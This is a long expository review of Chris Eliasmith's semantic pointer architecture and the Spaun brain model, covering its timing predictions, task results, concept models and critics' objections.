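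A gate can also transform what passes through it. If the thalamus supplies a vector $\mathbf X$ and the visual area holds $\mathbf V$, working memory receives $\mathbf V\circledast\mathbf X$. Choosing $\mathbf X=(1,0,0,\dots)$ copies $\mathbf V$ unchanged, and other choices bind or unbind it on the way. The group's model of 373,000 neurons used circuits of this kind to answer questions. After it saw

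$$\mathbf{statement}+\mathbf{blue}\circledast\mathbf{circle}+\mathbf{red}\circledast\mathbf{square}$$

and then $\mathbf{question}+\mathbf{red}$, its motor area held a vector closest to "square". Two general rules, one for statements and one for questions, could handle any question in this format.

The evidence that brains route information through gates like these comes from vision. Bruce Bobier, another member of the laboratory, modelled how attention selects part of a scene, and the draft compares his model with recordings from monkeys. Attention shifted the centres of cells' receptive fields, the patches of the scene to which they respond, by 31.4 per cent in both the monkeys and the model. But receptive fields shrank by 12.1 per cent in the monkeys and grew by 8.7 per cent in the model. Eliasmith calls the results consistent, because the recordings came from two animals and the model's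 simulated animals varied widely. That may be right, but with so few monkeys and so much variation, the change in size is a weak test of the model.

Each rule adds only about 100 neurons to the basal ganglia, half of them in the striatum. The striatum has 55 million neurons, so the draft estimates that a full-sized brain could hold about a million rules. The estimate does not explain how a brain would acquire them.

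### How long a step takes

Gurney's original neurons responded instantly, so they were not useful for predicting timing. Stewart and colleagues replaced each one with 20 spiking neurons and took the speeds of the neurotransmitters from published measurements, which left no adjustable parameters that affected the timing. In these circuits, the excitatory transmitter glutamate has a time constant of about 2 milliseconds, and the inhibitory transmitter GABA has one of about 6 to 10 milliseconds.

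In the model, an action's output neurons stopped firing 15.1 milliseconds after its utility suddenly rose. In rats, the corresponding neurons stop firing 14 to 17 milliseconds after a similar input. *Biological cognition* concedes that matching one run to one experiment is only minimal support. The model also predicts that selection takes about 14 milliseconds when the top two utilities are far apart and 38 when they are nearly equal. This prediction is more demanding, but Eliasmith knew of no test of it when he wrote the draft.

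A full trip round the loop takes longer, at 34 to 44 milliseconds for a simple action, such as replacing A with B, and 59 to 73 for one that reroutes information between cortical areas. Cognitive models built on production rules, such as ACT-R and Soar, conventionally use 50 milliseconds per step, a figure their builders obtained by fitting human behaviour.

Neither range includes 50 milliseconds. Eliasmith's explanation is that the tasks behind the convention mixed simple and complex steps, and that 50 is their average. It is impressive that measurements of neurotransmitters lead to figures even close to a number from psychology experiments. But a mixture of the two kinds of step could average almost anything from 34 to 73 milliseconds, so a proper test would require working out which steps a task needs before timing people doing it.

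The Tower of Hanoi offers something closer to that. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Stewart and Eliasmith, in *Neural Cognitive Modelling*, built a model of 150,640 neurons that solves it from any legal starting position using 19 rules. The rules follow a strategy that Herbert Simon described in 1975: pick the largest disc that is out of place, find what blocks it, and make moving the obstacle the new goal. The model stores its unfinished goals as one vector, such as

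$$\mathbf{D}_4\circledast\mathbf C+\mathbf{D}_3\circledast\mathbf B+\mathbf{D}_2\circledast\mathbf C,$$

which means disc 4 to peg C, disc 3 to peg B and disc 2 to peg C.

Expert players pause before moves 1, 5, 9 and 13 of the four-disc puzzle, when they have to form a new set of goals. The model's delays were roughly similar, though Stewart and Eliasmith acknowledged that the match was not exact. Older symbolic models fit the human times better, but they do not explain how neurons produce them. The neural model had one free parameter, which set how strongly new goals enter its memory. It had no working eyes or hands, so the modellers fed it the disc positions directly and read its chosen moves from its motor neurons.

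### Spaun

Spaun, the Semantic Pointer Architecture Unified Network, joins this control system to vision and movement. Eliasmith and his colleagues published it in *Science* in November 2012. Its 2.5 million neurons represent about 20 brain areas. The laboratory's counts of the connections between neurons differ widely. *BioSpaun* gives about 8 billion, while *Large-Scale Synthesis of Functional Spiking Neural Circuits* (Stewart and Eliasmith, 2014) gives 60 billion.

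Spaun has a single fixed eye, which sees images of handwritten or typed characters. Each image appears for 150 milliseconds, followed by a blank of the same length. Spaun's only output is a simulated arm with realistic mass and inertia, which writes the answers. The letter A and a digit specify the next task. The examples below mostly follow *Spaun*, a poster by Bekolay, Stewart and colleagues.

| Code | Task | Example |
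|---|---|---|
| A0 | Copy drawing | Reproduce a handwritten 2 in the same style |
| A1 | Image recognition | Write the digit in Spaun's own handwriting |
| A2 | Gambling | Find the best of three slot machines as the odds change |
| A3 | List memory | Write back 0 1 5 8 7 3 |
| A4 | Counting | Start at 3, count on 5 and write 8 |
| A5 | Question answering | Give the second number in a list, or the position of the 8 |
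| A6 | Rapid variable creation | Given 0014 → 14 and 0094 → 94, complete 0074 |
| A7 | Fluid reasoning | Given 1, 11, 111 and 4, 44, 444, complete 5, 55 |

The model can do the tasks in any order, without anyone altering it between them. But it contains rules that the modellers wrote for each task, an issue that reviewers of the book later raised.

*Spaun* (Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith, 2012) describes some of these rules and a list-memory trial in a slightly smaller, earlier version of the model. The input is A, 3, an opening bracket, the digits 4, 3, 2 and 6, a closing bracket and a question mark. The A triggers a rule that prepares part of working memory to record a new task, and the 3 identifies the task. The opening bracket triggers a rule that opens the route from vision to working memory.

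The visual hierarchy then compresses the image of the 4 to a semantic pointer. Spaun maps this to the conceptual pointer **FOUR**, binds it to a vector for the first position, and adds the result to working memory. The other digits follow. About two seconds into the trial, one group of neurons holds an approximation of

$$\mathbf{FOUR}\circledast\mathbf P_1+\mathbf{THREE}\circledast\mathbf P_2+\mathbf{TWO}\circledast\mathbf P_3+\mathbf{SIX}\circledast\mathbf P_4.$$

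When Spaun sees the question mark, its basal ganglia open the route from memory to the motor system. Unbinding $\mathbf P_1$ produces a vector close to **FOUR**, which Spaun maps to a compact motor command and then expands into the joint forces that draw a 4. Spaun repeats this process for each position until its arm has written the whole list.

### How Spaun's performance compared with people's

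Spaun recognised handwritten digits with 94 per cent accuracy, within about four points of people. On the fluid-reasoning task it scored 88 per cent. People average 89 per cent on the five problems in Raven's 36-item test that require only this kind of induction, and guessing would score 13 per cent. The paper describes Spaun's score as "match-adjusted". People choose from eight options, whereas Spaun has to write its answer, so the raw scores would not be directly comparable. Spaun's problems also use strings of digits instead of Raven's shapes.

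List memory allowed a closer comparison between Spaun and people. For each list length, the researchers ran 40 new copies of Spaun, each with randomly drawn neurons. Like people, the copies remembered the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. Their scores fit the human data well, but not exactly. Of 22 average scores from a human experiment, 17 fell within the model's 95 per cent confidence intervals. About 21 should have done so if Spaun's true averages equalled people's and the human averages had no sampling error, but the human averages do have some.

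Stewart and colleagues reported that the earlier version took 419 milliseconds per silent counting step, compared with 344 plus or minus 135 for humans. A model could easily fall within such a wide range. The model's method is more informative than its timing. To add 3 to 4, it keeps the running total in one memory, the number of steps required in a second, and the number taken so far in a third. It stops when the number of steps taken equals the number required.

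The rapid variable creation task comes from a puzzle by Robert Hadley. After hearing that "biffle biffle rose zarple" becomes "rose zarple", and a couple of similar examples, people can tell that "biffle biffle quoggie zarple" becomes "quoggie zarple", although "quoggie" is new to them. Hadley argued that no neural architecture of the time could do this as quickly as people can. In 2012 Eliasmith and his colleagues presented Spaun as the first architecture that could, using a version of the task with digits. Spaun's connection strengths change only in the gambling task, and that learning did not harm its performance on the other tasks.

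The larger claim in 2012 was that no earlier large-scale spiking-neuron model had linked its activity to a variety of observable behaviours. Other groups had simulated far more neurons, up to 100 billion, but their models did not perform tasks like these. *Science* soon published a correction to the paper. In a poster that cites the 2013 book, Bekolay and colleagues repeat the scores of 94 and 88 per cent, which suggests that the correction did not change them.

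*A whole-task brain model of associative recognition* (2023), which uses the same modelling framework for a single memory task, describes Spaun's evaluation as limited to local neural effects and qualitative effects on behaviour. This is fair to most of Spaun's tasks but slightly harsh on the list-memory result, which is quantitative. The 2023 paper went further by comparing its model's activity over time with recordings from across the human brain.

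### What Spaun could not do

The *Science* paper describes the model's limits. Spaun cannot learn a completely new task. Its gaze and attention are fixed, so it cannot choose what to look at, and its concepts are mostly limited to the digits 0 to 9. Many brain areas are missing, and those included have too few neurons and perform only some of the functions they have in a real brain. The variability of its spikes does not always match that of real neurons. Eliasmith and his colleagues set most of the connection strengths by optimisation, and they said little about how such a brain could develop from birth.

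Even for copy drawing, the modellers supplied five ways of drawing each digit and a mapping from visual pointers to pen movements. Spaun extrapolates from these to copy an unfamiliar 2, and its copies preserve slants and loops quite well.

### More realistic neurons, and a larger model

The neuroscientist Henry Markram dismissed Spaun as "not a brain model" because its neurons are so simple. Eliasmith, Jan Gosmann and Choo replied with *BioSpaun*, in which they replaced the neurons in selected areas with detailed ones, each with 20 compartments and nine kinds of ion channel. Accuracy stayed at 94 per cent when they did this in the area that represents recognised digits.

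The detailed neurons also let the researchers simulate tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks the sodium channels neurons need to fire. Recognition barely suffered with half of the channels blocked but fell to chance at 72 per cent. In a frontal area that keeps track of the current task, blocking about 20 per cent disrupted behaviour. Spaun often failed to finish counting and gave no answer, while in the list task it began to write and then stopped partway. Losing track of the task explains both failures. The researchers called the work preliminary, and nobody had yet checked these effects in living animals.

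Choo rebuilt and enlarged the model in a 2018 thesis, *Spaun 2.0*. This version has about 6.6 million neurons and performs 12 tasks. It is more accurate than the original on list memory and the two induction tasks, its arm adapts to unfamiliar forces, and it can process colour images of 256 by 256 pixels. It also uses spiking neurons in the small part of the motor system where the original did not. In a March 2023 talk, Eliasmith gave its size as 6.3 million neurons and 20 billion connections, and said that it could sort images into a thousand categories, though less accurately than his group's best non-spiking network.

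Spaun 2.0's most interesting addition is the ability to follow instructions. An experimenter can tell it to write a particular digit whenever it sees a police car, or to use the result of one step in a later one. In Eliasmith's most elaborate example, the model saw 1 become 3 and 2 become 4, and inferred that the pattern was to add two. It then reported the second number in a list, 7, and added two to every number in the list, writing 6, 9 and 4. Finally, it added two to the position it had been asked about, 2, and wrote 4.

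This loosens the original restriction on new tasks, since an experimenter can combine familiar operations in ways the modellers did not list beforehand, but the modellers still supply the operations. Spaun 2.0 also keeps the single fixed eye and has roughly one neuron for every 16,000 in a human brain.

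## What did later studies and reviewers make of the theory?

In *Concepts as semantic pointers* (2016), Blouw, Solodkin, Eliasmith and the Waterloo philosopher Paul Thagard extended the theory from Spaun's digits to concepts in general. They wanted to reconcile three views of what people store when they learn a concept.

On the prototype view, people store a summary of a category's typical features, which explains why they classify a robin as a bird faster than they do a penguin. On the exemplar view, they store individual members, which explains why they can easily classify an odd-looking thing that closely resembles one they have already encountered. On the theory view, they store beliefs about what makes a thing what it is. Blouw (2011), in *A Dynamic Account of the Structure of Concepts*, cites Frank Keil's finding that young children still called a horse a horse when they knew that someone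 had disguised it as a zebra.

No view easily explains all three findings. Some theorists therefore proposed hybrids, in which one concept contains several kinds of structure. Others, such as the philosopher Edouard Machery, would drop the notion of a concept and study prototypes, exemplars and theories as separate things. Blouw and colleagues proposed instead that all three effects come from semantic pointers. In Blouw's earlier thesis, a concept is a single pointer that the brain transforms in different ways for different tasks.

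### One memory that fits two theories

A forerunner of the 2016 model shows how this could work. Hunsberger, Blouw and colleagues (2013), in *A Neural Model of Human Image Categorization*, built a network of about 25,000 spiking neurons that compresses a 900-pixel image into a pointer of 225 numbers. During training, the network binds the pointer for each picture, $\mathbf P_i$, to a vector for its category label, $\mathbf L_i$, and adds up the results:

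$$\mathbf M=\sum_i \mathbf P_i\circledast\mathbf L_i .$$

To classify a new picture $\mathbf P$, it unbinds $\mathbf P$ from $\mathbf M$ and chooses the label most similar to the result.

Hunsberger and colleagues ran the same model on two experiments that had supported rival theories of how people categorize. In 1968 Michael Posner and Steven Keele taught people to sort distorted versions of dot patterns. People later classified the undistorted originals well, although they had never seen them, and psychologists took this as evidence for prototypes. In 1993 Glenn Regehr and Lee Brooks used imaginary animals called builders and diggers. Some test animals closely resembled a training animal from the opposite category. People made more mistakes on these when every animal had its own distinctive parts than when the animals shared interchangeable parts, which suggested that people were remembering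 individual animals. Hunsberger and colleagues reported that their model matched human performance in both experiments with no free parameters.

The algebra helps to explain why. If the label vectors are unrelated, the score for category $c$ is roughly

$$s_c\approx\sum_{i\in c}\mathbf P\cdot\mathbf P_i=\mathbf P\cdot\sum_{i\in c}\mathbf P_i .$$

The first expression adds up the new picture's similarity to every stored example, as an exemplar theorist would. It equals the second expression, which compares the picture with the sum of the examples, and that sum points in the same direction as their average, or prototype.

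For example, a new builder might have similarities of 0.3 and 0.3 to two stored builders, and 0.9 and 0.1 to two stored diggers. The totals are 0.6 for builders and 1.0 for diggers, so one close resemblance makes the model wrongly classify the animal as a digger. With interchangeable parts, the animals all resemble one another more, and the similarities might be 0.7 and 0.6 for the builders and 0.8 and 0.4 for the diggers. The totals are then 1.3 and 1.2, so the model correctly classifies the animal as a builder.

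This result is parsimonious, but it doesn't show which theory is right, because the model fits both experiments by making the two views coincide. Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, had already shown that a model that stores only separate experiences can retrieve an abstracted prototype. Blouw and colleagues reported that their 2016 model replicated data from all three traditions, including the theory view. This shows that semantic pointers can produce these effects, but not that people use them.

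A better test would use cases where the theories make different predictions. Many exemplar models give one near-identical example more weight than several moderately similar ones, while a simple sum does not. Brain imaging may also help. In *From cognitive abstraction to adaptive behavior* (2026), a study of concept learning in autistic adolescents, activity followed a prototype model in four brain clusters and an exemplar model in only one. A single additive memory would not produce two patterns. Blouw and colleagues could answer that the brain has several such memories, since their claim is about the kind of representation, not its location. But they would then have to explain why the memories behave differently.

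They also have neural competitors. *A neural network model of hippocampal contributions to category learning* (2023) describes a model that stores separate traces of individual examples in one pathway of a simulated hippocampus. Its builders did not design it to use any particular strategy for forming categories.

### Knowledge, and concepts that people share

The theory view requires a pointer to hold more than appearances. *What's on the Inside Counts* (2016), an account of how children acquire concepts, writes out Eliasmith's pointer for "robin":

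$$\mathbf{robin}=\mathbf{perceptual}\circledast\mathbf{robinPercept}+\mathbf{isA}\circledast\mathbf{bird}+\mathbf{indicates}\circledast\mathbf{spring}+\dots$$

A pointer for Keil's disguised horse could likewise combine a zebra's appearance with the fact that the animal is a horse. Unbinding the perceptual term would yield stripes, and unbinding the "isA" term would yield "horse". The children relied on the animal's category. The formula allows either answer, so a separate process has to select between them.

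A theory is also more than a list of facts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Concepts* gives the example of flu, where people know that the virus causes the runny nose, not just that the two go together. A modeller can bind "virus" to the role of cause and "runny nose" to the role of effect, but the brain would still need rules for reasoning with those roles.

The six criteria Blouw had set for a theory of concepts in his thesis were scope, publicity, categorisation, content, compositionality and neural plausibility. Publicity, the requirement that different people can have the same concept, is difficult for semantic pointers to meet. In Blouw's account, a concept's content depends on everything the brain could do with its pointer, and no two people know exactly the same things about, say, water. Jerry Fodor held that people share a concept only if their concepts are strictly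 identical. Blouw replied that similarity is enough. But if each brain starts with its own random vectors, the vectors will not be similar across people, so the similarity has to lie in how each person's pointers relate to one another.

In his later doctoral thesis, *Inferential Role Semantics for Natural Language* (2017), Blouw based his account of linguistic meaning on the norms that govern which inferences speakers may draw. He argued that it is a mistake to derive such an account from a prior theory of mental representation. His approach is compatible with semantic pointers as a theory of how brains work, but it gives them a smaller role in explaining what words mean.

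### A network with 117,659 concepts

The categorisation models used a handful of categories. To test whether semantic pointers work with a vocabulary as large as an adult's, Crawford and two co-authors encoded WordNet, a hand-built database that groups English words by sense and links the senses. They used two kinds of link, "is a kind of" and "is part of".

Each concept received a random identity vector of 512 numbers and a semantic pointer that lists its links:

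$$\mathbf{dog}=\mathbf{isA}\circledast\mathbf{canine}_{ID}+\mathbf{partOf}\circledast\mathbf{pack}_{ID}.$$

Unbinding "isA" from this pointer gives a noisy version of the identity vector for "canine". An associative memory then supplies the semantic pointer for "canine", which the network can query in turn. This memory works like a clean-up memory but returns a different vector from the one it recognises. Each step takes 100 milliseconds of simulated time.

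| Test | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Follow one link from a concept | 2,000 | 100% |
| Decide whether a chain of "isA" links joins two concepts | 800 | 95.5% |
| Find the concept that fills a given role in a sentence | 2,411 | 99.6% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent on the second test. The sentences in the third test assigned random concepts to up to six roles, which Crawford and his co-authors called a crude approximation. Their 2015 journal version also included sentences with nested structure.

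The network has 2,506,980 neurons, which would fill about 14.7 square millimetres of cortex. The associative memory accounts for 94 per cent of them, at 20 neurons per concept. Because adding a concept takes so few neurons, the network is good evidence that the representation can handle a large vocabulary. It doesn't show how a brain acquires a vocabulary, because lexicographers compiled the links and the researchers calculated the connection strengths from them. The network also lacks a mechanism for choosing the next query or feeding an answer back in. The researchers didn't test the links in reverse, from "canine" to "dog", because this would have needed more complex control.

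### Is convolution enough?

In 2011 Thagard and Terrence Stewart extended the use of convolution to creativity, proposing that creative ideas arise when the brain convolves existing representations into new ones. *From Something Old to Something New* (2022) repeats Thagard's comparison with braided hair, whose strands form something new but can still be separated.

Critics replied in 2016 that convolution's algebraic properties make it unsuitable for this role on its own. For example, the convolution of two vectors resembles neither of them, whereas a new idea usually has something in common with its sources. Convolution also ignores order, so combining "house" and "boat" would give the same result for a houseboat and a boathouse. The critics proposed adding a second way of combining vectors and using semantic pointers as the inputs. Addition, for example, produces a vector that resembles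 both sources.

That remedy has its own problem, because the usual argument that unbinding leaves only harmless noise depends on the vectors being random, and pointers compressed from sights and sounds are not. Hunsberger's classifier shows that convolution can work with pointers made from images, although the classifier only had to distinguish a few labels.

Thagard later treated emotions and the self as nested bindings. In his account, an emotion binds together a situation, a bodily reaction, an appraisal and a self, which is already a bundle of bindings. Every level adds noise. Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026), in *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind*, object that this account relies most heavily on convolution where convolution is weakest. To explain why you felt afraid, you would have to take the emotion apart and find, say, a judgement of threat in the appraisal role, and they doubt that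 approximate unbinding can do this reliably.

The WordNet model is a partial answer. It avoids deep nesting by keeping only a concept's immediate links in each pointer and retrieving a clean vector at every step. But this works only for items already in the memory, and an emotion someone feels for the first time would not be there.

Chuma and colleagues promote their own architecture, which binds two strings of ones and zeros by shifting one and comparing it with the other digit by digit. A computer can reverse this operation exactly, but they concede that the reversal would be only approximate in a noisy brain. They report no cognitive experiments, and their criticism of convolution is stronger than their case that brains use the alternative.

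### Endorsements and reviews

The publisher's description of Eliasmith's book includes endorsements from two prominent scientists. Lawrence Barsalou, whose experiments supply much of the book's evidence on shallow and deep meaning, praised a "powerful new approach for integrating cognition and neuroscience." The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski wrote that "categories and semantics emerge from the architecture." Publishers collect endorsements to sell books, so these are weaker evidence than reviews. Sejnowski's remark is also generous, since modellers assign many of the vectors by hand.

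Bekolay (2015), in *Synthesizing Symbolicism and Connectionism* on the laboratory's blog, reported that Thagard called the architecture a new synthesis of the symbolic and connectionist traditions. Thagard belonged to the same research centre and co-wrote the 2016 paper on concepts, so he was hardly a detached judge. Rappe (2020), a doctoral student in Munich, was also favourable, but she was reviewing Thagard's *Brain-Mind*, which builds on Eliasmith's theory.

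Trent Bricken's *Book Review* is much more critical. Bricken already admired vector symbolic architectures and had hoped the book would explain how a brain decides what to bind and how to organise its memory. He concluded that it "over promised and under delivered," though he was glad it existed and recommended it as an introduction to the field.

He mainly objects that the modellers hard-coded the difficult parts. For example, they gave the Tower of Hanoi model its strategy and built the reasoning procedure into the model of Raven's matrices. His objection is largely right, even for the models that infer rules or follow new instructions.

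Bricken also objects that random vectors have meaning only for the people who assign them. The WordNet pointers are a partial answer. "Fox" and "dog" share the term $\mathbf{isA}\circledast\mathbf{canine}_{ID}$, so their pointers are similar even though their identity vectors are random. If each pointer had one other, unrelated term of equal size, their dot product would be about 0.5. However, people wrote down the links that produce this similarity, and Bricken wants to know how an animal would discover them.

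He finds the clean-up memory implausible because it compares a query with every stored pattern separately. He would have preferred Hopfield networks or sparse distributed memory, Pentti Kanerva's scheme for spreading each memory over many storage locations. Eliasmith's group can reply that the comparisons happen in parallel and need few neurons. In his 2014 thesis, Crawford also began to explore how such a memory could be learned from examples. One learning rule stored the vectors in the connections, while another made individual neurons more selective. His simulations used 64 dimensions, compared with 512 in the WordNet model.

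Bricken says that the book's method of chaining memories repeats an idea that Tony Plate called chunking in his doctoral thesis, and that the book does not cite Plate for it. Eliasmith does credit Plate with the binding method. Nobody seems to have published a reply to the complaint about chunking.

Bricken's broadest criticism is that the Neural Engineering Framework makes anything look biologically plausible, because it can turn almost any function into neurons. The best reply comes from the draft of the book's sixth chapter, *Biological cognition*. It describes Xuan Choo's model of memory for lists, which has two free parameters that he set using other experiments. Like Spaun, the model remembers the beginnings and ends of lists best. When the researchers simulated the same equations without neurons, this pattern no longer matched the human data, and scaling the vectors to a constant length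 did not restore the match. The neurons produced the pattern because they approach their maximum firing rates as the stored vector grows, which gradually limits its length. Bricken liked this result. The neurons do affect behaviour here, although the modeller influences where the limit begins by choosing the range of values they can represent.

He is less impressed by the anatomy and suspects that the book calls one component the "hippocampus" only because that component has to remember the start of a sequence. The draft partly concedes this, saying that a more sophisticated hippocampus model would make the system more plausible.

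### Where do the error signals come from?

The computer scientist Christian Huyck reviewed the book in *Cognitive Systems Research* under the title *Programming a Cognitive Architecture with Simulated Neurons* (2017). His lecture slides, *Neural Cognitive Architectures*, describe Spaun's learning as weak and Spaun as "a pretty weak cognitive architecture," unlike that of a human or a rat. The slides give little argument for this. Bricken makes a more specific objection about learning, asking how a brain calculates its errors and how the error signal reaches the right neurons.

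Part of Bricken's objection comes from a misunderstanding. He asks how a single "decoder neuron" could store and calculate an error, but decoders are mathematical weights, not neurons. He acknowledged that he had not read the original book on the framework. Most of the connections also do not learn, so they need no error signal.

The question does apply to connections that learn. In the draft, Eliasmith describes a rule devised by Trevor Bekolay, a member of his laboratory. It builds on spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a connection strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if the order is reversed. Bekolay's version considers spikes in groups of three, which fits experiments on real synapses better than pairs do, and adds an error signal from elsewhere in the brain. Leaving out the spike timing, the change in the connection from neuron $i$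 to neuron $j$ is

$$\Delta\omega_{ij}=\kappa\,\alpha_j\,(\mathbf e_j\cdot\mathbf E)\,a_i .$$

Here $\kappa$ is the learning rate, $a_i$ is the sending neuron's activity, and $\mathbf E$ is the difference between the desired and actual outputs. The receiving neuron's gain and preferred direction, $\alpha_j$ and $\mathbf e_j$, determine how much of the error affects that neuron. This answers Bricken's question about targeting, provided the connections carrying the error match each neuron's preferred direction.

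The draft says that networks can use the rule to learn to select actions in the basal ganglia, choose reasoning strategies that suit the context, and perform circular convolution. The architecture therefore has some account of learning, but its weak point is the source of the error signal $\mathbf E$. In the draft's simplest demonstration, a small circuit can compute $\mathbf E$ by comparing the input with the output, because the network only has to copy a number. A network learning convolution needs the correct result for each pair of vectors, and a brain that could already calculate those results would have little need to learn the operation.

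Eliasmith suggests dopamine as one possible signal. Dopamine neurons typically fire more after an unexpected reward and less when an expected reward does not arrive, although the draft says they fire more in both cases. This signal suits Spaun's gambling task, but it does not carry enough information to correct each of the 500 numbers in a semantic pointer.
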